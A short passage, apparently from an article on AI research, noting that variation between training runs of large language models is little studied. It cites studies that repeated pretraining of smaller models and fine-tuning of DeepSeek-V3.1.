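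Researchers have barely tested how much the largest models vary between training runs. Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten models and evaluated them on standard benchmarks rather than stress tests. DeepSeek-V3.1 has nearly 100 times as many parameters as those models, but Schreiber and Goldstein repeated only its fine-tuning, twice. No developer appears to have published a comparison of two full pretraining runs of a leading model that differ only in the random seed.
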